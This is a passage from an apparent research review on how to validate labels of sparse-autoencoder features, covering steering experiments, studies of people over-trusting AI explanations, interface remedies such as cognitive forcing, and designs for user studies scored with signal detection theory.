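One early feature responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Given the prompt "She saw", the model wrote about a teacher when the feature was set to a moderate strength. At a high strength, it wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing text that ended in "primary". The label "primary" correctly describes the input, but a user who expected the model to write "primary" would probably reject the label. Similarly, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

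A feature from a late layer has the opposite problem. It promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable setting, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. But the feature's input score is 0, which means that none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are on its list of hair words. Someone who labeled it from its top examples could easily miss what it does.

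These scores are better at finding features tied to particular words than abstract ones. A feature that detects sarcasm would have a low input score unless it also promoted the words it fires on. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, yet the Golden Gate Bridge feature, from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, both detects and produces its subject. A high output score is therefore a good reason to take a steering test seriously, but a low one doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

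### One feature at several strengths

A label can also seem right after one steering run and doubtful after a second. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested features at a range of strengths, both alone and in groups of three. They also steered along random directions of matching size to distinguish the feature's effects from those of disturbing the model.

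In Gemma-2-2B, they labeled one feature as an AI's disclaimer about itself, of the "as a large language model, I don't…" kind, together with comparisons to humans. They then asked the model questions such as what fascinates it, and collected 36 answers at each setting:

| Steering setting | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers written mainly as "we" |
|---|---|---|
| +200 | 97.2% | 0% |
| 0 (no steering) | 97.2% | 5.6% |
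| −100 | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| −200 | 61.1% | 100% |

A user who only turned this feature up would see no more disclaimers than before, because nearly every answer already had one. Turning it down reduces disclaimers, as a user would expect from the label, but it also makes the model speak as "we", which a user would not expect. The text at −200 was as varied as unsteered text, so damage doesn't explain the change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature is active but only part of what it causes.

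That seems right for this feature, but negative settings call for some caution. An SAE feature's activation never falls below zero, so a strongly negative setting can put the model in a state that the feature would never produce by itself. The "we" voice may be an effect of that state, and if so, it would be reasonable to leave it out of the label.

Their example from Qwen3-1.7B doesn't have this problem, because the unexpected result came from turning the feature up. They had labeled this feature as an AI disclaimer too, but setting it to +500 cut disclaimers from 87.5% of answers to 34.4%. The model wrote in a contemplative, philosophical voice instead. But only 12 of 96 answers passed a test for low repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

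The original label may also have been a bad one. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen gave the feature's four strongest examples to two fresh copies of a language model, both described introspective reflection and neither mentioned disclaimers. The contemplative voice that steering produced is roughly what one would expect from a feature for introspective reflection. Steering was useful here, but it may have exposed an ordinary labelling mistake rather than a real mismatch between when the feature fires and what it does.

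They don't estimate how common such gaps are. They checked 50 Qwen features using a rule fixed in advance. The rule flagged one feature, but its steered text was a repetitive string of words and commas. The check could have missed real cases because Qwen's text was already degrading at the strengths that changed its style.

Steering features together revealed effects that steering each one alone did not. Turning down any one of three Qwen features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When all three were turned down by the same amount, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented codes. Turning down other sets of three produced no such answers in 360. The larger total disturbance explains part of the difference, since turning down one of the original three features twice as far produced such codes in 1 of 90 answers. Even so, a user who switches off one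 feature and sees no change can't conclude that the feature does nothing, because other features may be compensating for it.

### The dispute over how well features steer

If steering usually fails even when labels are right, a failed test is weak evidence against any particular label. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) seemed to suggest in *AxBench* that steering does usually fail. They took 500 labels from Neuronpedia for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models, and tried to make the models include each labeled concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model separately rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

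| Method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.615 |
| Difference in means, a direction computed from texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| The SAE feature with that label | 0.165 |
| The SAE feature that best detects the concept in labeled texts | 0.157 |

Any answer rated above zero on every criterion scores at least 1 overall, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one steered answer in six included the concept, followed the instruction and was readable.

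The low score for SAE features means that most of these labels would fail a steering test. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which came from an automatic method that favours individual words over broader ideas. Prompting scored higher, but that doesn't help someone check a label, because a prompt that makes a model write about baseball can't show what feature 6,000 means.

Their last two rows complicate that explanation. Using labeled texts to choose features raised the concept detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it didn't improve steering, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the features that detect a concept often aren't the ones that make the model produce it.

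Arad and colleagues reran the test on the larger Gemma model, keeping only features with high output scores. They describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues published, but their own runs without the filter had already scored higher than those. Filtering raised the score in their own runs from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at the other. The gain is still worthwhile, but filtering also removed the concepts whose features had low output scores, so the higher scores cover an easier set.

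Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity separated posts with the tag from posts without it. They dropped features with very low output scores and rare tags, then kept the 50 best-matched feature-tag pairs from each site.

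On several sites, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. When the judge rated only whether the concept appeared, steering nearly matched prompting. Dropping the output-score filter made little difference, so most of the improvement came from matching features to tags. The selected features also beat random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the gain didn't come only from better wording.

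This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who also used labeled texts to choose features and gained nothing. The results most likely differ because Wu and colleagues needed a feature for every concept on their list, including concepts for which the SAE may have had no good feature. Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches and discard the rest. Jørgensen and Hansen also used common topics with simple names, which made prompting work better too.

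The two results are compatible. Many labels on a public site will fail a steering test, as Jørgensen and Hansen themselves found with 100 random labels from Neuronpedia. A carefully matched feature and label will still often pass. It is unclear how far this extends beyond Gemma, because they couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach.

### When people rate the steered text

All these scores depend on ratings from a language model acting as a judge. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether the judge favoured some steering methods more than people would, in a small trial with Danish bachelor's students on a course at their university. The students tended to be more generous than the judge on some of the ratings, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge was biased.

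This evidence is weak. Jørgensen and Hansen say the sample was small and suggest a more thorough study, and they report neither the number of students nor their scores. A small trial that finds no clear bias could easily have missed one. More generous ratings also aren't necessarily more accurate, since people may give credit for anything loosely related to the label.

The answers that Jørgensen and Hansen list as the judge's mistakes show how hard this is to settle. In each case the judge decided that the labeled concept was absent:

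- With a "training" feature turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth.
- With a "cavalry" feature, it explained an ambiguous sentence about a chicken by bringing in a horse.
- With a "spain" feature, it wrote a piece of code with its comment and message in Spanish.

For validation, the zeros may be the more accurate scores, because each output fits a narrower or neighbouring meaning at least as well as it fits the label. The first feature could represent bodybuilding, the second horses and the third the Spanish language. The zeros do seem harsh as a measure of whether steering had a relevant effect, since most people would see the connections.

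The texts that activate the "spain" feature could show whether it represents the country or the language. If it fires on a Mexican recipe written in Spanish but not on an English article about Madrid, the label should be "Spanish language". More steering probably wouldn't help, because steering towards Spain and steering towards Spanish may produce very similar text.

### What a user can misread

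Users will naturally push the slider further to get a clearer result, but this often makes the result less clear. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. All had roughly the same safe range, beyond which the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made models worse at following instructions, and that in earlier layers the concept itself eventually faded too. *Mind the coherence gap* reports that a steering method from the company Goodfire had similar trouble keeping text coherent.

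Damaged text can look like a strong result. A screen full of "school" would tempt most people to label Arad and colleagues' feature "school", when it responds to "primary". Milder damage is harder to notice, and automatic checks may not catch it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that some sets of answers passed the usual checks, which look for very short answers and immediate repetition of a word or character, even though the answers' vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. An interface could easily show their measure of variety next to the slider, although they haven't compared it with human judgement.

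Fluent text can also mislead people, because a striking answer seems to need an explanation. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed Qwen along random directions and prompted it for a fascinating question, its answers included the origin of the universe and the philosophy of mathematics. A user who saw either answer on a feature's page could easily infer a label from it. But these directions weren't features, so their apparent meaning was no more real than that of the random directions in BERT. If the page also showed the results of a few random pushes of the same size, users could see how much of the feature's apparent effect any such push might produce.

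Users may also miss a feature's other effects if they test only the subject they have in mind. Anthropic found that turning up a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration did, even though the anti-abortion feature didn't seem to fire on text about immigration. Someone who steered that feature and asked only about abortion would have seen the effect they expected from the label and missed the effect on immigration.

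No published study appears to have tested whether a steering panel makes people's judgements of features more accurate. ConceptViz users rated its steering view highly, and Parkhamchuk and Payne's experts could steer while writing labels, but neither study compared people with and without steering. The Danish students rated finished text and didn't have to work out what a feature meant.

A panel could plausibly help with some features and do harm with others. It should help with a feature like the one for "hair", whose effect on the output may not show in its top examples. But with the "primary" feature, someone who had already found the right label from the examples might change their mind after seeing the model write "school".

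## Do explanation interfaces lead people to accept wrong explanations?

Explanation interfaces often do lead people to accept wrong explanations, judging by experiments on tools that explain a model's predictions. Those experiments used tasks such as pricing houses and checking facts, so applying their results to SAE features is an inference. In both settings, someone sees a machine's answer next to material that seems to support it and has to decide whether to accept it. On a feature dashboard, the answer is the automatic label and the supporting material is mostly examples.

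### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use one of two standard tools to inspect a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Both tools chart how much each input, such as age or education, raises or lowers the prediction. The setup deliberately included six problems that data scientists encounter in ordinary work. For example, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

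Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers asked a question about each one and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding it. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. One who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

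In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts in which the researchers had deliberately swapped the names of the inputs, so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were. Few people in either group voiced suspicion. The two groups were about equally willing to use the model, with about two-thirds of all participants leaning towards using it.

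Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% of participants accurately described what the axis marked "score" measured, and about half did not understand it at all. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model.

Everyone in both studies had a tool, so Kaur and colleagues can't say whether the tools made people more trusting than they would otherwise have been. But unlike the ConceptViz and SAEfarer studies, the survey gave some people a wrong explanation to see whether they objected. The equivalent test on a feature page would show one feature's examples under another feature's label. That should be easier to notice than a swapped chart, because the examples would plainly not fit the label. A label that is only too narrow or too broad would be much harder to catch.

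### Why a clearer model can hide its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and people saw either its full formula or only its prediction. The predictions were practically identical across the four versions, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

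People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. On ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula's estimate was far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

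The researchers suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the odd apartment. In their last experiment, they warned some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people made better estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. The difference also disappeared in an earlier experiment, in which people priced every apartment before they met the model. This is weaker evidence that estimating first helps, because the researchers did not randomly assign people within one experiment to estimate first or not.

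A feature dashboard is also crowded, and the detail that refutes a label may be a single word in one of the weaker examples. The experiments suggest that adding panels could make such a detail easier to miss. They also suggest that people can understand exactly what a label implies without noticing that it's wrong. For example, someone could understand the label "Space Shuttle" and still miss the snippet in which somebody "shuttled" between two cities.

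### What newer experiments have found

Research since 2025 has mostly shifted to explanations written by language models, which resemble automatic feature labels more than charts or formulas do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when they had clickable sources.

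*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found a similar increase in agreement, but the increase was clear only for correct advice. People accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so these results do not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

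In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that their participants were unlikely to be able to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones. An explanation that argued for the answer raised this to 58.0%, and one that gave arguments for and against it lowered it to 46.9%. People called the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided one 72% of the time.

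Palod and colleagues' results don't fully support their description of one-sided explanations as persuasive but not informative. Those explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4, so people became somewhat better at telling them apart. Each group also had only 25 people, who made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations could plausibly be due to chance.

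*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is a clear counterexample. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. When the AI was wrong, 47.5% of those who saw a language model's explanation still found the right answer, compared with 27.5% of those who saw only its prediction. Those who saw explanations also agreed more with correct predictions. The explanations probably helped because LSAT questions contain what a reader needs to check an argument, while a physics problem may require knowledge the reader doesn't have.

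Giving people evidence they can check may also limit the harm. In *Show me the evidence* (January 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could click to open two documents of evidence for each claim. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. However, people without an explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, compared with 55% to 57% for those with one).

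These studies use different measures, so results can be compared only within each row of the table. "Resisted" means people rejected or overrode wrong advice, chose to do more research or, for the LSAT, found the right answer.

| Study | Explanation added | Used correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 60.4% to 74.0% | 45.8% to 42.0% |
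| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4% to 67.7% | 45.8% to 53.1% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written explanation | 69.9% to 74.6% | 40.0% to 37.7% |
| *Show me the evidence* | Reasons for the verdict, beside the evidence | 72.8% to 76.1% | 64.5% to 60.5% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | Language model's reasoning | 62.5% to 89.2% | 27.5% to 47.5% |

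Explanations increased the use of correct advice in every row, though not always significantly. Their effect on wrong advice varied and was best where people could check the reasoning or saw both sides. A feature dashboard gives readers something to check, since the examples are right below the label. But the label could also discourage people from reading many of the examples, just as the explanations discouraged people from reading the evidence documents. Reading every example also won't help if the examples are misleading.

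### Making people answer first

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people think before they can accept the machine's answer. The term comes from medicine, where doctors may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea in a study with 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Three versions of the interface used forcing, making people answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

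| How often people picked the right ingredient | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, but people working alone still did far better on those meals. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the overall figures were nearly equal, people in the forcing groups must have done about five points worse when the AI was right.

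People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but not as more mentally demanding. Those who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, which is another reason not to treat the high ratings of SAE tools as evidence of accuracy. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

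People who answer before seeing the machine's answer are still influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates and then saw an AI's. On average, they moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's, and further under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, but it also means a wrong suggestion moves them about halfway to the wrong answer.

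Other interventions have had similarly mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, saw a language model's advice and answered again. Changes to the advice, such as a disclaimer or highlighting of uncertain passages, made people rely less on wrong advice. But the changes generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice, and in some cases people became more confident after making the wrong decision.

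The kind of thinking an interface demands also seems to affect over-reliance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before deciding whether its draft was ready. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought it was more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step changed. Asking both kinds of question may have been no better than asking one, and possibly worse.

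### Showing evidence for and against

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that the problem starts with giving people a recommendation at all. He compares a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then justifies it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you're considering and gives you evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence, and he calls this approach evaluative AI. In an informal poll at one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though people may feel differently when they're busy. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more effort to use and that users may prefer a simple recommendation.

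*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. The second saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. The third saw evidence for and against each of the three price levels, with no prediction. The model's prediction was wrong for half the houses.

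| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction reduced agreement with wrong predictions by about 20 points, whether or not people saw evidence for the other prices. It also led people to reject many correct predictions, but showing evidence for every price prevented most of these rejections. The version with evidence for every price took no longer than the others, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better.

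Le and colleagues calculated the evidence with a formula that also shows what an example on a feature page is worth. For a hypothesis $h$ and an observation $x$, the weight of evidence is

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the observation favours neither side. Suppose a reader is choosing between the labels "coffee" and "espresso". If the feature would fire on 80% of passages about espresso under either label, seeing it fire on one has a weight of $\log(0.8/0.8) = 0$. If it would fire on 80% of passages about filter coffee when "coffee" is right, but only 5% when "espresso" is right, seeing it fire on one has a weight of $\log(0.8/0.05) \approx 2.8$ in favour of "coffee". A page full of espresso examples could therefore look like strong support for "espresso" without helping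 the reader choose between the two labels.

Presenting both sides doesn't help if the evidence is misleading. For one expensive house, all the model's evidence supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up experiment, everyone who saw this display and explained their choice chose "medium".

### What this could mean for feature pages

No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on SAE features, so the following designs are untested.

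The simplest change would be to hide the automatic label until the user has written one. Neuronpedia puts the label at the top of the page, where people are likely to see it before they read any examples. Hiding it would at least show what users think the feature means before they see the automatic label. If the two labels agreed, that would be weak confirmation, since both come from much the same examples. Disagreement would be more useful, because it would prompt the user to look for a text that fits only one label.

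When a user types in a new sentence, the page could instead ask them to predict whether the feature will fire, and only then show the activation. Unlike comparing two labels, this can show that both the user and the labelling model are wrong.

A warning like the one about the odd apartment could mark examples that don't seem to fit the label. The chart in ConceptViz already includes such examples, but users have to notice them. The apartment warning worked in an experiment where the researchers knew which cases were odd. Software would have to estimate which examples don't fit, and users might take the absence of a warning as a sign that the label is right.

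A for-and-against page would list several possible labels and show which texts support or count against each one. The nearest existing tool may be *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which uses concepts found in an image to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Features don't come with a known list of labels, as skin cancer does with diagnoses, so someone has to write them. A language model could suggest some, and users should be able to add their own, since the right label may not be among the suggestions.

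Whether showing evidence is worthwhile depends partly on how often automatic labels are wrong. In the house-price experiment, showing evidence for every price made people 20.6 percentage points less likely to accept wrong advice and 6.6 points more likely to reject correct advice. If the two mistakes are equally bad and people behave the same way whatever the error rate, showing evidence does more good than harm only when more than about 24% of the advice is wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that 38% of the labels they checked failed at least one of their criteria, but only 4% were plainly false. By those figures, showing evidence would help someone who needs a precise label and might slightly harm someone who only needs the general subject.

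Writing labels and predictions also takes effort. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to consider, which rules out most browsing. A researcher skimming 200 features for something interesting would probably resent writing 200 labels, and might start typing anything to reveal the answer. It would make more sense to ask for a label or a prediction only when someone is about to rely on a feature, for example by building an alarm on it or citing it in a paper.

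## How could a study show that an interface improves validation?

To test any of these designs, researchers would have to know which labels are right, and nobody has a list of features' true meanings. Researchers can make artificial data and choose the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,200 random directions in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of SAE they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. But these artificial features have no texts to read, so researchers can't use them to test whether a person understands a dashboard. A study of real features needs another way to judge which labels are right.

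### Real activations and planted mistakes

The simplest substitute is a feature's activations on text that participants haven't seen. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its labelling texts and its test texts from separate sets of articles, about 500,000 tokens each. It also has each of two language models test the other's labels instead of its own.

Real activations show whether a prediction was right, but someone can predict well from a wrong label if the passages that don't activate the feature are all about other subjects. The test may also contain clues unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about structural shortcuts of this kind in automatic scoring data. A group given no labels or examples, as in the image experiments, would show how much such clues help. The study should also use more than one draw of examples, because van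 der Ben and colleagues found that a new draw can change which labels score best.

A study can test more directly whether people notice mistakes by including labels that are deliberately wrong. Researchers show some features with a correct label and others with a wrong one, and ask participants to accept or reject each label. Most of the wrong labels should be only slightly too broad or too narrow, because a label taken from an unrelated feature would be too easy to reject. The wrong labels should also match the correct ones in length and style, or people may recognise them by their wording.

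Researchers also need to check the labels they treat as correct. If one has a flaw they missed, a participant who notices it and rejects the label will be marked wrong, and an interface that helps people notice such flaws will look worse than it is.

### Features matched to annotated concepts

Researchers can instead start from concepts that people have already marked in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this with two photograph collections. One shows birds and is annotated for 312 attributes, such as belly pattern. The other shows everyday scenes and lists the objects in each.

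For each feature, they recorded whether it fired on each image and compared that with the annotations. Their measure of agreement, the F1 score, combines coverage and sensitivity:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{coverage} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A feature with 60% coverage and 75% sensitivity for a concept has an F1 score of 0.67. Because an SAE may split one concept between several features, the method can match a concept to a small group of features. It selects the feature that best matches the concept, sets aside the images on which that feature fires, and then selects the feature that best matches the remaining images. It stops when another feature no longer raises the F1 score or, in the main experiments, after three features. The group counts as active when any member fires, so the method works better for a concept divided into alternatives,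 such as shades of red, than for a combination such as "striped belly".

A good match can still be a coincidence. If most birds with striped bellies were photographed near water, a water feature would match "striped belly" fairly well. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one respect. Image-editing software might turn a plain belly into a striped one while keeping the same bird, pose and background, or remove every umbrella from a street scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand, then calculated

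$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting off as 0 and on as 1, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the matched features always switched on when an attribute was added and off when one was removed, the bird score would be $1 - (-1) = 2$. The scene edits only remove objects, so the highest possible scene score is 1. A score of zero means no consistent response in the right direction.

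The matching score fell clearly when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Some existing measures failed this check, and one gave the untrained SAE a better score than the trained ones. But the two new measures sometimes gave conflicting results. With TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. A study should therefore require a feature to pass both tests before treating the matched concept as its meaning.

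Such a study could show people a feature matched to "striped belly" under either that label or the name of a concept that often appears with it. The edited pairs would show which label was right. The main weakness, as Klotz and colleagues acknowledge, is that the matches depend on the quality of the annotations. If nobody annotated wet feathers, even a perfectly consistent feature for them would have no match. Selecting well-matched features would also favour familiar concepts with short names, which are probably the easiest to validate.

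Their method covers only images. For text, researchers would need documents with reliable tags, such as the Stack Exchange posts that Jørgensen and Hansen used, and pairs of passages that differ in one respect. An existing automatic measure would be a poor substitute, because *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* found that standard measures for image SAEs did not correlate with one another or with simulation scores.

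### Sentences that nearly fit

For text features, near misses are easier to obtain than annotations. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to omit second meanings. They test labels on sentences that don't activate the feature but are similar to ones that do, instead of choosing non-activating sentences at random. If an espresso feature is labeled "coffee", these might be sentences about filter coffee, which fit the label but don't activate the feature.

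This harder test exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also improved the labels by describing each feature as a set of separate components and refining the description through a branching series of revisions.

Near misses of this kind reveal labels that are too broad. To find labels that are too narrow, researchers need texts just outside the label that still activate the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, look for both kinds of mistake, using inputs outside the label that activate a feature and paraphrases that stop it from activating.

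Liu and colleagues test descriptions on both matching texts and near misses, then combine the two success rates with a harmonic mean, which penalises a low value on either. A description with rates of 100% and 20% scores 33%, where an ordinary average would give 60%. A description must reach at least 80% on both to pass.

A feature may fail to activate on a sentence that fits its label because the label is too broad, or because absorption has left a gap in the feature, as with the "starts with S" feature that misses "short". Researchers must decide in advance whether a label has to mention such gaps to count as correct.

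### Features from a network that has learned nothing

A study could include features from a network with random weights, to find out how much of their apparent meaning comes from the text rather than from what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. A language model then labeled 100 features from each SAE and judged the labels.

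In the larger models, the fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automatic scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance level.

This last result helps explain the others. Even in a random network, "coffee" normally enters with the same vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "coffee". The label "coffee" would be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about coffee. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, a difference that the fuzzing scores did not reflect.

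If people found the random-network features just as meaningful, a meaningful-looking feature wouldn't be evidence that the network had learned the concept. People could still have read the features correctly, since their labels might predict the activations perfectly. If people found the features less meaningful despite similar scores, they would be noticing something the scores don't measure, perhaps that the features track single words instead of ideas. In either case, a study shouldn't count a label as wrong just because the feature came from a random network.

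*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers a useful format for this control. One annotator looked at 200 shuffled features from four sources in a trained model without knowing each feature's source. The annotator classified each feature as superficial, conceptual or uninterpretable and tried to guess its source. Researchers could add features from a random network and use more annotators.

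Follow-ups in 2026 had mixed results. Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, the features' directions had to stay near their random starting points, and the labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. But this restriction still lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and it doesn't limit the training of the encoder, which determines when a feature fires. When they fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

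*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found no coherent features in random versions of three language models. It examined the models' raw dimensions rather than SAE features, so the SAE may bring out the word-level patterns that Heap and colleagues saw.

### Why accuracy can favour the worse interface

Once a study has correct and wrong labels, it needs a fair way to score users' decisions about them. In a hypothetical example, a user judges 50 correct and 50 wrong labels with each of two interfaces.

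| Invented example | First interface | Second interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Ability to tell them apart ($d'$) | 1.03 | 1.68 |
| Lean ($c$) | −0.77 | 0 |
| Accuracy if 90% of labels were correct | 85% | 80% |

The second interface is better at helping the user catch mistakes. But if 90% of the labels were correct and the user accepted correct and incorrect labels at the same rates as before, the user would be more accurate with the first interface. Someone who accepted every label without reading anything would be 90% accurate, which is higher than the user's accuracy with either interface.

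Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones from a general readiness to accept. It uses two formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the share of correct labels the user accepts, and $F$ is the share of wrong labels the user accepts. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 90% becomes 1.28. For the first interface, $d'$ is therefore 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03.

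The theory assumes that each label gives the user a stronger or weaker impression that it is correct. These impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels, and the user accepts any label whose impression exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is $d'$, which is 0 when the user can't tell correct labels from wrong ones. The position of the threshold is $c$, which is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves and negative when the user leans towards accepting.

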